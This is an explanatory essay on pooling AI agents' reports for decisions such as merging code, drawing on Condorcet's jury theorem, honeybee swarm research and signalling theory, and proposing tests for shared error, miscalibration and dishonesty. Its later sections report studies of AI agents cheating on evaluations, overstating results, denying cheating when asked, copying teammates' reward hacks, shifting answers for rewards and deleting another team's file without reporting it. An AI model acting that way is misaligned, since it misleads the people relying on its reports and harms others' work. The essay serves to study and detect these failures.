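# Keeping reports honest when AI agents pool information: lessons from honeybee swarms, incentives and quorums

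## The task: turning many agents' reports into one decision

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task on its own: it reads files, runs tools and writes up what it found. Developers often give several agents the same question and combine the answers, hoping the group will be wrong less often than any one member. Companies use such groups to check facts, review code and grade the output of other models. People use juries and committees for the same reason. A honeybee swarm does something similar when it settles on one nest site after several hundred bees have gone looking.

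The difficulty appears even in a simple case, such as a software company deciding whether to merge a code change into the main version of its program. Nine AI agents each inspect the change and answer "safe" or "unsafe", and may also say how sure they are. A short script counts the answers and merges the change if at least five agents answered "safe".

A *report* is anything one agent tells the others or the script, whether an answer, an estimate or an endorsement, with or without a stated confidence. The *aggregator* is the rule, program or agent that turns many reports into one decision, in this case the script. The *panel* is the set of agents whose reports the aggregator pools on one question, in this case the nine agents. The panel is needed because the aggregator can't establish for itself whether the code is safe and has only the reports to go on.

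### What a majority can achieve

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest result on votes of this kind, his jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. The members are also independent, so one member's being right does not change the odds that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

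For a panel of *n* agents with *n* odd, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances of every winning count *k*:

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Let each of the nine agents be right 70% of the time. The sum then runs over five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes:

$$0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1556 + 0.0404 \approx 0.901$$

If nine independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time. With three such agents the figure is 78.4%, and with twenty-five it is about 98%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the effect reverses when each agent is right less than half the time. If nine independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time.

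Even this ideal panel will usually look divided. All nine agents give the right answer in only 4% of cases. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) derives a formula for how often a panel splits with at least two votes on each side. By that formula, nine agents who are each right 70% of the time will split this way in about 80% of cases, so a reviewer who treats every split as a malfunction will usually be wrong. A wider margin does make the majority more likely to be right. If safe and unsafe changes are equally common and the agents judge both equally well, a 5–4 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone, while a 6–3 majority is right about 93% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy of 90.1% is an average over narrow and wide margins.

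### Four ways the reports can fail

The calculation deals with one kind of failure, *random noise*, which is error that differs from agent to agent and tends to cancel in a group. For example, one agent skims a file that another reads closely, and on the next change the reverse happens. Collecting more reports reduces this error, but three other kinds of failure can remain however many reports are counted.

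*Miscalibration* is a mismatch between how sure an agent claims to be and how often it is right. It doesn't affect a plain vote count, which ignores confidence, but such a count also loses any useful information in the confidence levels. An aggregator could instead treat the reports as independent, start from even odds and multiply together the odds that each report implies. If six agents report "unsafe" and two "safe", all at 70%, and a ninth reports "safe" at 99%, the ninth report outweighs the rest and the aggregator calculates a 77% chance that the change is safe. If the ninth agent is in fact right only 70% of the time when it claims 99%, the correct figure is about 7%, so its overconfidence has reversed the decision. The company needs to record how the agent's past claims turned out and adjust its stated confidence to match.

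*Shared error* breaks the independence assumption even when the agents don't communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who never influence one another can still err together because they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods. For the nine agents, the common cause might be overlapping training data or a code comment that misdescribes what a function does.

A small change to the example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose half of all changes are unsafe, and every agent passes 95% of the safe ones but catches only 45% of the unsafe ones. Each agent is still right 70% of the time. A majority vote of the nine agents passes practically every safe change but catches just 38% of the unsafe ones, so it is right 69% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. Nearly all of its mistakes are unsafe changes it passes, which the company set up the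 panel to catch.

Measurements on real models suggest that this is usual. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 items to nine language models from seven model families. Each item asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, their majority would have been correct about 94% of the time. The actual majority was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli did not test code review and cautions that correlations there may differ.

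Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, did include code review, as one of four approve-or-reject tasks. They also worked out what happens when a panel with shared errors grows without limit. In their model each agent's judgement is part common to all and part its own, and *ρ* is the resulting correlation between any two agents. The majority's error rate then stops falling at

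$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For pairs of downloadable models from different families, Li and Hai estimated average correlations of roughly 0.6 across the tasks. With *p* at 0.7 and *ρ* at 0.6, even an infinitely large panel would be right only about 75% of the time.

Combining reports can still improve accuracy when agents share some of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that ran on the same model but received their input in different forms. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote of the three was 87.7% accurate, better than any one of them alone. Adding copies of the same agent mostly repeats its mistakes, so reducing shared error depends on using agents that look at different information or look at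 it in different ways.

*Strategic misreporting* means reporting something other than what one believes because doing so earns a reward or serves a goal. An agent whose developer scores it on the number of changes merged per day has a reason to answer "safe" whatever it found. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, include this among the risks they study in simulated groups of AI agents. An agent with private information omits, distorts or invents details to raise its own payoff, and the agents that depend on it act on the misleading report while the work appears to go smoothly. In their experiments on incentives, telling agents to behave fairly often failed to prevent exploitation when it still raised an agent's payoff and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. The constraints they name include audits and *incentive-compatible* reporting,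 a reward rule under which an agent does best by reporting what it believes. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that whoever delegates work to a better-informed agent with its own goals has to design the incentives along with the task.

A voting rule can give an agent a reason to misreport even when the agent wants the panel to get the answer right, and a different rule can remove that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a nine-member jury, and the same argument applies to the code change. An agent that found no fault reasons that its vote matters only if the other eight split 4–4. Five inspections would then favour "safe" and four "unsafe", which leaves a 70% chance that the change is safe. If a bad merge would do serious harm, 70% is too low, and the agent votes "unsafe"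 against its own finding. If all nine reason this way, the panel blocks every change, including those that all nine believe to be safe. The reasoning undermines itself, because each agent assumes that the others vote sincerely, and whether language models reason like this in practice is a separate question.

The aggregator cannot tell from the count which of these failures has occurred. A vote of seven to two for merging looks the same whether two agents made mistakes, seven share a blind spot or three are lying. Fixing the wrong failure wastes money at best. A bigger reward for accuracy does little to help an agent that cannot see the bug, and a correction based on past performance does not protect against an agent that reports honestly until a lie would gain it the most.

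### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and this swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred *scouts* look for a new home. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, *American Scientist*, 2006) describes how the swarm chooses one.

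The scouts search separately and find a dozen or more cavities. A scout that has inspected an acceptable one flies back and performs a *waggle dance* on the surface of the swarm, a repeated run whose angle and duration indicate the direction and distance of the site. She repeats the run more often for a better site, 100 times or more for an excellent cavity and perhaps a dozen for a mediocre one. Other scouts follow the dance and fly out, but each inspects the cavity herself and dances for it only if she finds it good. A scout revisits her site several times and makes about 15 fewer runs after each visit, until she stops dancing. Support for a poor site therefore dies out quickly, while a good site gains scouts faster than it loses them.

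The scouts respond to how many of them are at the site, and no bee counts the dances. Once about 15 scouts are there at the same time, they return and rouse the swarm for flight. That number is a *quorum*, the level of support at which a group acts, usually short of unanimity. When the researchers offered swarms one excellent box and four mediocre ones, they chose the excellent box in four out of five trials.

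Honeybee swarms resemble the nine agents fairly closely. In both, many inspectors with limited individual accuracy each examine something and report with more or less emphasis, and a rule with no access to the truth combines their reports. Bees are also practical to study. O'Bryan, Beier and Salas (2020), in *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence*, point out that animal societies are comparatively simple and that biologists can record individual behaviour precisely over long periods, so they can trace a group's success to particular mechanisms. Seeley and his colleagues could tag every bee in a small swarm and film every dance.

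*Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List, Elsholtz and Seeley, 2008) used a computer model to connect the swarm to Condorcet's theorem. The simulated scouts chose well when they followed other scouts' dances to sites but judged each site for themselves. When they copied dances without inspecting the sites, support could build up for a bad site by chance. The paper presents its hypotheses as claims about the model, which apply to real bees only so far as the model behaves as they do. It also assumes that scouts differ in their information but never in their preferences.

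That assumption is the weakest point of the comparison. All the bees in a swarm live with the result of its decision, whereas AI agents may come from different developers, be rewarded differently or work for an attacker. They may also share training data, and some can see every other report at once, which no scout can. Even for real scouts, noise and honesty have to be measured. A method that works in a swarm may not work for AI agents, so it needs to be tested on them before anyone relies on it to merge code.

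The designer of the nine-agent panel has several tasks, in roughly this order. The first is to find out how reports go wrong, both among the bees whose methods look worth borrowing and among the agents themselves. The second is to keep the nine assessments separate until every agent has reported. The designer then decides how much an agent's stated confidence should count, how to score it once the truth is known, and how to reward honesty when the truth never becomes known. Next come checks to filter out bad reports and a way to resolve disagreement when some agents will not change their positions. The designer sets the number of "safe" reports needed to merge last, because it depends on how well the earlier steps have worked.

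## How noisy and how honest honeybee reports are

A scout's dance indicates where a site is and how good she found it. Biologists have measured the error in both by marking and filming individual bees, and they found that a single bee's dance is a poor guide to either. Testing whether a bee reports honestly is harder.

### How well one scout reports a site's quality

In July 2007 Seeley's group took four swarms of about 8,000 bees each to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. The island has hardly any trees, so there were few natural cavities to distract the scouts. Each swarm could choose between two nest boxes that differed only in volume, an excellent 40-litre one and a middling 15-litre one. By Seeley's figures, a colony has a 74% chance of surviving the winter in the larger size and a 28% chance in the smaller. Observers caught the first few scouts to arrive at each box, marked them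 with paint and filmed every dance they did back at the swarm. Over seven trials they followed 41 scouts from the larger box and 37 from the smaller.

Scouts from the larger box, an excellent nest site, performed an average of 89 dance circuits, a circuit being one waggle run and the loop back to its start. Scouts from the smaller box, a middling site, averaged 29. The standard deviations were 93 and 49, larger than the averages. Four fifths of the scouts from the larger box danced, compared with about half of those from the smaller box. A bee who follows one dancer therefore learns little about how good the site is.

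The difference becomes clear when many scouts report. The researchers drew scouts at random from the two sets of records and compared their combined circuits. With one scout per box, the scout from the larger box had danced more in 81% of comparisons (apparently leaving out ties, since so many scouts never danced). With two per box the figure was 85%, and with six it was 100%. That last figure rests on only 40 comparisons and is probably flattering. If the combined totals were roughly normally distributed, the chance that *n* scouts from the larger box would out-dance *n* from the smaller would be

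$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(89-29)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{93^2+49^2}}\right)$$

which gives about 92% for six scouts per box and nearly 99% for fifteen. Both calculations treat the scouts' errors as independent, the assumption that failed so badly for the language models in Kohli's test.

Adding up reports can't help while only one bee knows of a site. On the morning of 17 July, scouts found the two boxes within six minutes of each other. The bee from the larger box danced 162 circuits, and the bee from the smaller one did not dance. When the dance ended, observers counted 23 bees outside the larger box and none outside the other, 40 metres away. The swarm was lucky that the silent bee had found the worse site. The risk of losing a good site this way is reduced because discoverers are more likely to dance than other scouts. Of the 14 bees that first found a box, 12 danced after their first visit, compared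 with 35 of the 64 that came later. The researchers don't know what causes the difference.

### How often the whole swarm chooses well

The test with one excellent box and four middling ones used the same two box sizes, and swarms chose the excellent box in four of five trials. Seeley's group moved the excellent box to a different position for each trial and did not tell the people counting scouts where it was. They also removed bees that danced for natural cavities. In all four successful trials, scouts found a middling box before the excellent one, about four hours earlier in two of them.

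A swarm choosing at random would do this well less than 1% of the time, so the experiment shows that swarms beat chance. But with only five trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 28% to over 99%, so we learn little about how reliable swarms are.

In the failed trial, two scouts found the excellent box but neither danced for it, so the swarm settled on a middling one. No scout gave a wrong report, and a better way of combining the dances would not have helped, because none of the dances were for the excellent box.

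### How well a dance gives the location

Directions are noisy too. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* describes filming 24 foragers as they danced for a feeder and then testing how well each bee knew the way. Nearly every dancer made at least one waggle run that pointed more than 60 degrees off target. The bees that knew the way better danced no more precisely than the others, which suggests that much of the error enters when a bee reports what she knows.

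Much of this error cancels out when the runs within a single dance are averaged. *Analysis of the Waggle Dance Motion of Honeybees* found that the angles of individual waggle runs varied widely but that their average pointed very close to the feeder. According to *Intra-dance variation among waggle runs and the design of efficient protocols*, nestmates do average the runs they follow.

Reports of distance contain an error that repetition does not remove. McHenry, Schürch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dancing on the edge* that each bee converts distance into the duration of her waggle run on her own scale, so two bees who have flown to the same feeder can consistently give different durations for it. This resembles miscalibration in an AI agent, which is also specific to the individual and recurs. McHenry and colleagues also marked every worker in two colonies of about 3,000 bees and traced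 who had recruited whom. The dancers recruited at most 3.5% as many nestmates as a simulation of perfectly efficient recruitment predicted. Recruitment fails if a follower does not attend to the dance, decides not to act on it or cannot find the place.

The size of the audience also affects how precisely bees dance. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, trained foragers to a feeder 500 metres from the hive and used a suction device to thin out the bees on the *dance floor*, the part of the comb where dancers perform. Over 15 trials they compared floors holding about 251, 139 and 59 bees. When dancers had fewer followers, they were less likely to dance, and the direction and distance they indicated varied more from one run to the next.

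To separate the effect of followers from that of crowding, Lin and colleagues kept the dance floor equally crowded but replaced some of the adults with bees less than three days old, which don't follow dances. When about 41% of the bees on the floor were young, dancers varied more in the directions they signaled but not in the distances. The number of followers a dancer had did not predict her precision, so this experiment only partly supports the first. James Nieh, one of the researchers, suggests in UC San Diego's *Bee Dancing is Better with the Right Audience* that such feedback may matter in engineered swarms too. That is reasonable, but the experiments involved only foraging bees.

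### Is the imprecision useful?

Biologists have long disagreed about why selection has left the dance so imprecise. According to the *tuned-error hypothesis*, the scatter is an adaptation. Flowers usually grow in patches, so a colony does better if recruits spread out over the patch than if they all land where the dancer fed. The alternative is that bees dance as precisely as their bodies and senses allow.

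Weidenmüller and Seeley (1999), in *Imprecision in waggle dances of the honeybee (Apis mellifera)*, saw a way to test the first idea. A nest entrance is a single hole, so spreading recruits around it would be pointless, and dances for nest sites ought to be more precise than dances for food. They analysed 422 dances and measured the *divergence angle*. A bee's waggle runs tend to point to one side of the target after a left turn and to the other side after a right turn, and the divergence angle is the gap between the two average directions. In all four colonies it was smaller for nest sites:

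| Colony and distance | Dances for an empty nest box | Dances for a feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Colony 3, 200 m | 13.2° | 28.5° |
| Colony 2, 300 m | 5.3° | 22.8° |
| Colony 4, 300 m | 6.0° | 24.6° |
| Colony 1, 400 m | 9.7° | 16.9° |

They also put a piece of honeycomb inside one nest box 400 metres away. The scouts fed on the honey, and the divergence angle in their dances was 17.5 degrees, about the same as for a feeder at that distance.

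Later evidence mostly counts against the tuned-error hypothesis. When other biologists let foragers dance with a view of the sky, which bees can use to orient themselves, the divergence angle shrank and no longer showed the narrowing with distance that had first suggested tuning. *Honeybee linguistics* (2015) compared nearly 4,800 dances from three species and found that the area a dance advertised grew with distance, whereas the hypothesis predicts a constant area. *Honey Bee Workers That Are Pollen Stressed as Larvae Become Poor Foragers* reports that bees raised in colonies short of pollen gave more scattered directions as adults, which looks like a defect. Lin and colleagues likewise interpret their result as a limit on precision. Their dancers walked farther between runs when followers were scarce, apparently looking for an audience, and it is hard to repeat a precise movement while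 wandering over uneven comb.

However, the scouts' view of the sky does not explain away Weidenmüller and Seeley's result. When they hid the sun and blue sky from the fourth colony's scouts, those scouts still danced far more precisely than the same colony's foragers. The dance surface is a more serious objection, because scouts danced on a swarm and foragers on wax comb. The honeycomb test answers that objection, but only for one colony at one distance. Physical and sensory limits probably cause most of the scatter in food dances, and it remains unclear whether bees also dance more carefully for nest sites. Either way, the bees give designers no good reason to add random error to agents' reports.

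### What happened when dances misled

A report can be imprecise without being dishonest, and few experiments address honesty directly. The closest is by Oxman, Feinerman and Shafir (2026), in *Honey bees increase recruitment effort when dance information is honest*. They chose one forager at a time, always let her find sugar solution at a feeder, and controlled what happened to the other bees that arrived there. The other bees also found food in the "honest" treatment and found the feeder empty in the "liar" treatment. In the "unverified" treatment, the experimenters caught them on arrival, so they never fed or flew home. The experimenters then moved the feeder to a new place, let the same forager dance for it, and caught all the other bees that came.

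The treatment names are misleading. A "liar" had found food and danced for it as any forager would, but the experimenters made her report false by emptying the feeder for the other bees. She did not choose to deceive, and the experiment gave her no reason to. In the terms used for the AI panel, she is a sincere agent whose report is wrong.

When dancing for the new place, the honest bees, whose recruits had fed, performed more circuits over time, and the unverified bees, whose recruits had disappeared, performed fewer. The liars did not change. Oxman and colleagues also found no difference in follower behaviour between the treatments. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its title may suggest, because a record of sending nestmates to an empty feeder reduced neither a dancer's effort nor its audience.

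*Honeybees Adjust Their Dances Based on Information Reliability* (Steigman, 2026), an announcement for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, goes further and describes a mechanism that filters out misleading signals. The results for the misleading dancers don't support that. At most, misleading dances would make up a smaller share of the total as honest dancers danced more. The experiment also concerned foraging, and nobody has yet repeated it on a swarm. The same feedback might have little effect on a nest scout, because she shortens her dances after every visit however good the site is.

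### Why a scout has little reason to lie

If bees don't penalise a dancer for misleading them, something else has to keep their reports honest. Signalling theory describes when a receiver can believe a sender, and the most important condition for the swarm is shared interest. Worker bees rarely reproduce and instead raise the queen's offspring, and a scout who exaggerated the quality of a 15-litre hole would have to live in it herself. In Steigman's announcement, Sharoni Shafir similarly says that a forager recruits for the colony and not for personal interests, though his experiment did not measure this.

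Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled what happens as the interests of a sender and a receiver diverge. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, and sends a message before the receiver acts. The message costs nothing and nobody can verify it; economists call this *cheap talk*. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender becomes vague. The possible truths divide into intervals, and the message reveals only which interval the truth is in.

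The code change from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose its true safety is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the company wants to set its level of trust in the change equal to *θ*. The agent's reward is highest when the company sets it at *θ* + *b*, perhaps because the developer pays for merges. The number *b* is the agent's bias, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred level. When the company learns only which interval *θ* lies in, it does best to choose the midpoint. An agent whose *θ* falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, and this makes every interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. All the intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, so the largest possible number of them is the largest whole number *N* for which

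$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

With no bias, the agent can report *θ* exactly. With a bias of 0.01, it can send up to seven distinct messages. At 0.1 it can send only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", so even a glowing report means only "above 0.3". At 0.25 or more, all values of *θ* fall in a single interval, and the message conveys no information.

The company in this model knows the agent's bias and interprets the message accordingly, so it is never systematically misled, though it learns less than it would like. But if a script accepts every stated number as true, an agent with a modest bias could shift the script's decisions in whichever direction benefits the agent most.

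A penalty can also keep a sender honest, but only if the sender loses more by exaggerating than it gains. Requiring effort to send a signal is not enough. The bee who performed 162 circuits spent about six minutes on them, and she could have spent that time advertising a bad site. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studied a sender who can send messages without penalty but also has a second channel on which misreporting is penalized. As that penalty becomes small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk. A small penalty for false reports would therefore change little if the reward for them were large.

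A third possibility is that the receiver can check the report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender may withhold information but cannot lie about it. The swarm comes close to this, because a scout who follows a dance inspects the cavity before she dances for it. In the two-box experiment, 31 of the 41 marked scouts from the larger box danced after their first visit, compared with 16 of the 37 from the smaller one. An exaggerated dance would bring extra visitors to a poor site, but fewer than half of them would then dance for it. Inspection provides this protection even though followers don't keep track of who has misled them. In List, Elsholtz and Seeley's simulation, the protection disappeared when scouts copied dances without inspecting the sites. Scouts can still withhold information, as happened in the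 swarm that never heard about its best box.

### Which conditions AI agents may lack

Shared interest is the condition designers should be most cautious about assuming. If the developer of the nine code-reviewing agents rewards merges, all nine are biased in the same direction, and averaging their reports doesn't remove the bias. An agent working for an attacker may be so biased that its reports are worthless.

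By default, AI agents face no penalty for overstatement. A language model can write "99% sure" as easily as "60% sure", and a long defence of a bad change takes only a little more computing, which is no burden to the agent. A measure of effort like the bees' dance, such as the length of an agent's argument, would therefore be a particularly bad guide to quality. A designer who wants overstatement to have consequences has to create them, by recording what each agent claimed and penalising it when the claim proves wrong.

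Whether agents check one another depends on the task and on how the company has set up the panel. Code is relatively easy to check because a second agent can run the program and see whether it fails. A forecast about next year can't be checked yet. Even when checking is possible, an agent that endorses a colleague's report without opening the file it describes hasn't checked the report. A fresh inspection adds little if the inspector shares the first agent's blind spots.

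## Measuring how AI agents' reports go wrong

The software company with nine code-reviewing agents has an advantage over the biologists who film bees. It can give an agent the same code change a hundred times, alter one condition at a time and record everything the agent does. The company can therefore find out which failure its panel has before it pays for a remedy. Five tests cover most of what it needs:

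| Test | Result that signals trouble | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions with known answers | The majority does no better than one agent | Shared error |
| Compare stated confidence with accuracy | An agent is right 70% of the time when it claims 99% | Miscalibration |
| Compare reports with logs | A report describes a test that the agent never ran | Carelessness or misreporting |
| Change what the agent gains from an answer | Reports shift although the code is the same | Strategic misreporting |
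| Plant an agent that misreports | The panel's accuracy drops sharply | An aggregator that trusts reports too much |

### Questions with known answers

The company starts by collecting code changes whose outcomes it already knows, such as changes that caused an outage or ran for a year without trouble. Each agent judges every change without seeing the other agents' answers. The results show how accurate each agent is and how often several agents are wrong about the same change. Such shared errors eliminated nearly all the advantage of Kohli's panel.

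Twenty questions are too few to show reliably which of two agents is more accurate. If one agent is right 70% of the time and another 80%, the weaker agent will match or beat the stronger one on 29% of 20-question tests. Forty questions are still too few. If an agent gets 30 of 40 right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 60% to 86%, which includes both 70% and 80%.

The number of questions needed to tell an accuracy of *p*₁ from a benchmark of *p*₀ is approximately

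$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The constant 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₀ at 0.7 and *p*₁ at 0.8, the company needs about 153 questions. Comparing two agents takes more questions because both scores are noisy. If their errors are unrelated, each agent has to answer about 294. Agents that make many of the same mistakes can be compared with fewer questions if both answer the same set, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the better agent alone is right on 15% of the questions and the weaker agent alone is right on 5%, about 155 questions are enough.

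These numbers apply to safe and unsafe changes separately, because high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on the unsafe ones. To measure what share of unsafe changes its agents catch, a company needs about 150 unsafe changes. Few companies will have that many on file, so most will have to insert bugs into good code, and inserted bugs may be easier to spot than real ones.

An agent may also find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *solution contamination*. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but they passed only 26.1% without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for example, counted as cheating. The pass rate therefore overstated the models' skill by more than half. During the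 test, the company should block the agents' access to its old bug reports and, if possible, to the internet.

### Stated confidence against accuracy

The second test uses the same questions. The company groups an agent's answers by the confidence it stated and plots the share that were right in each group against that confidence. The points lie close to the diagonal if the agent is well calibrated and below it if the agent is overconfident.

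The highest group deserves the most attention, because one report at 99% can outweigh several at 70%. Twenty answers can be enough to reveal gross overconfidence in this group. An agent that is right 99% of the time has less than a 2% chance of making two or more errors in twenty answers, so a second error is a warning. Confirming the 99% figure takes many more answers, because the company would have to see about 300 without a mistake before it could rule out an error rate above 1%.

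Agents also show confidence by deciding that they have finished. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined 310 records of agents investigating faults in computer systems. Faulty verification was the strongest predictor of failure across the three models they studied, and they describe agents that "declare victory" without checking whether they have found the cause. They call one model, Gemini-3-Flash, overconfident, which is a fair description of its behaviour. But they did not compare stated probabilities with results, so nobody could use their data to adjust an agent's claim to be "90% sure".

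Unfounded confidence can also build up as agents pass reports along. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which agents worked one after another. In one case, the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence. Each agent might look well calibrated when tested alone, so the company should also plot the calibration of the final output.

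### Reports against logs

A log is the automatic record of which files an agent opened, which commands it ran and what came back. To check reports against the log, a reviewer takes a sample of them, lists the factual claims in each ("I ran the full test suite and it passed") and looks in the log for the event that would make each claim true. Some claims will have no support, and the log will contradict others. The reviewer also has to count important results that the agent left out, separately from the false or unsupported claims, because a report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. The log has to come from the system that runs the agent, because the agent's own summary of its work could contain the same errors as its reports.

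Current models do misstate their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated these results, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have wrongly concluded that AI could already automate AI R&D.

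*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also examines research papers that agents wrote. Reviews that took the underlying files into account revealed three kinds of failure. The study concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, can't be trusted on its own.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's cyber tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. This last finding bears most directly on honesty, because the models gave a false account of their own conduct when asked a plain question.

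The widest comparison between models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models from November 2026, the figure is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. If these rates carried over to code review and the panel's nine agents cheated independently, at least one agent would cheat in about 7% of decisions with GPT-6.2 Astra and 53% with Gemini 4 Neon.

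An agent can cheat without reporting falsely, though, for example by tampering with a test and saying so. Faisal describes a Gray Swan case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so a reviewer who checked only what agents had written would have missed the deletion.

Even with a full log, people can disagree about what went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems in which several models work as a team. Expert annotators read about 200 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. When three of them first labelled the same five records, their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose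 to 0.88 after they rewrote the definitions. A company that audits logs should write down its categories, have two people label the same sample and revise the categories until the labels match.

Most of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found were due to confusion. About 42% came from how developers had specified the system and its roles, 37% from coordination between agents and 21% from checking the result. Withholding information is one of the 14 types of failure, alongside forgetting the conversation, repeating steps and stopping too early. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation, so the proportions will have changed, but a designer who finds a bad report should still look for an ordinary mistake first.

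The audit should include decisions that turned out well. When Sebin and colleagues applied the same categories to newer models, they found repeated steps in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. Someone who had read only the failed runs might have blamed the failures on repetition. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so its findings are open to the same mistake. It does allow several labels for one failure, which is sensible when causes interact.

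### Changing what an answer earns

To test for strategic misreporting, the company keeps the evidence fixed and changes the reward. An agent reviews each of 200 code changes twice, once with neutral instructions and once with the added statement that its score rises with every merge. Language models vary from run to run, so some answers will flip by chance, but random flips should go in both directions about equally often. Suppose 24 answers change from "unsafe" to "safe" and 8 change the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the reward is very probably changing the reports. A third set of instructions that rewards blocked merges is a useful control because it should shift answers toward "unsafe".

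Kouremetis ran an experiment of roughly this kind with penalties. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the stricter wording also made the rules clearer, so the threat may not explain the whole drop. Four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. The remaining cheating shifted towards a different method, so an auditor who looked only for the original one would have overestimated the improvement.

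If the reports do not change, the agent has passed a fairly weak test. It may have learned during training to please whoever grades it, regardless of what the instructions offer, or it may behave differently because the situation resembles a test.

An agent may also behave differently when it can see its teammates' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate was 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier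 seen an empty record.

Vaid measured cheating to pass an automated check, which is close to false reporting because submitting work amounts to claiming that it is done. The company should therefore run the reward test on the whole panel as well as on single agents, since good results from single agents don't guarantee good results from the panel.

### Planting an agent that misreports

The fifth test measures how much damage one bad agent can do. The company replaces one of the nine with an agent instructed to support the wrong answer, and runs the known questions again.

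If nine independent agents, each right 70% of the time, took a plain majority vote, the majority would be right 90.1% of the time. If one of them always voted the wrong way instead, the majority's accuracy would fall to 80.6%. With two such agents, it would fall to 64.7%, below the 70% accuracy of a single honest agent.

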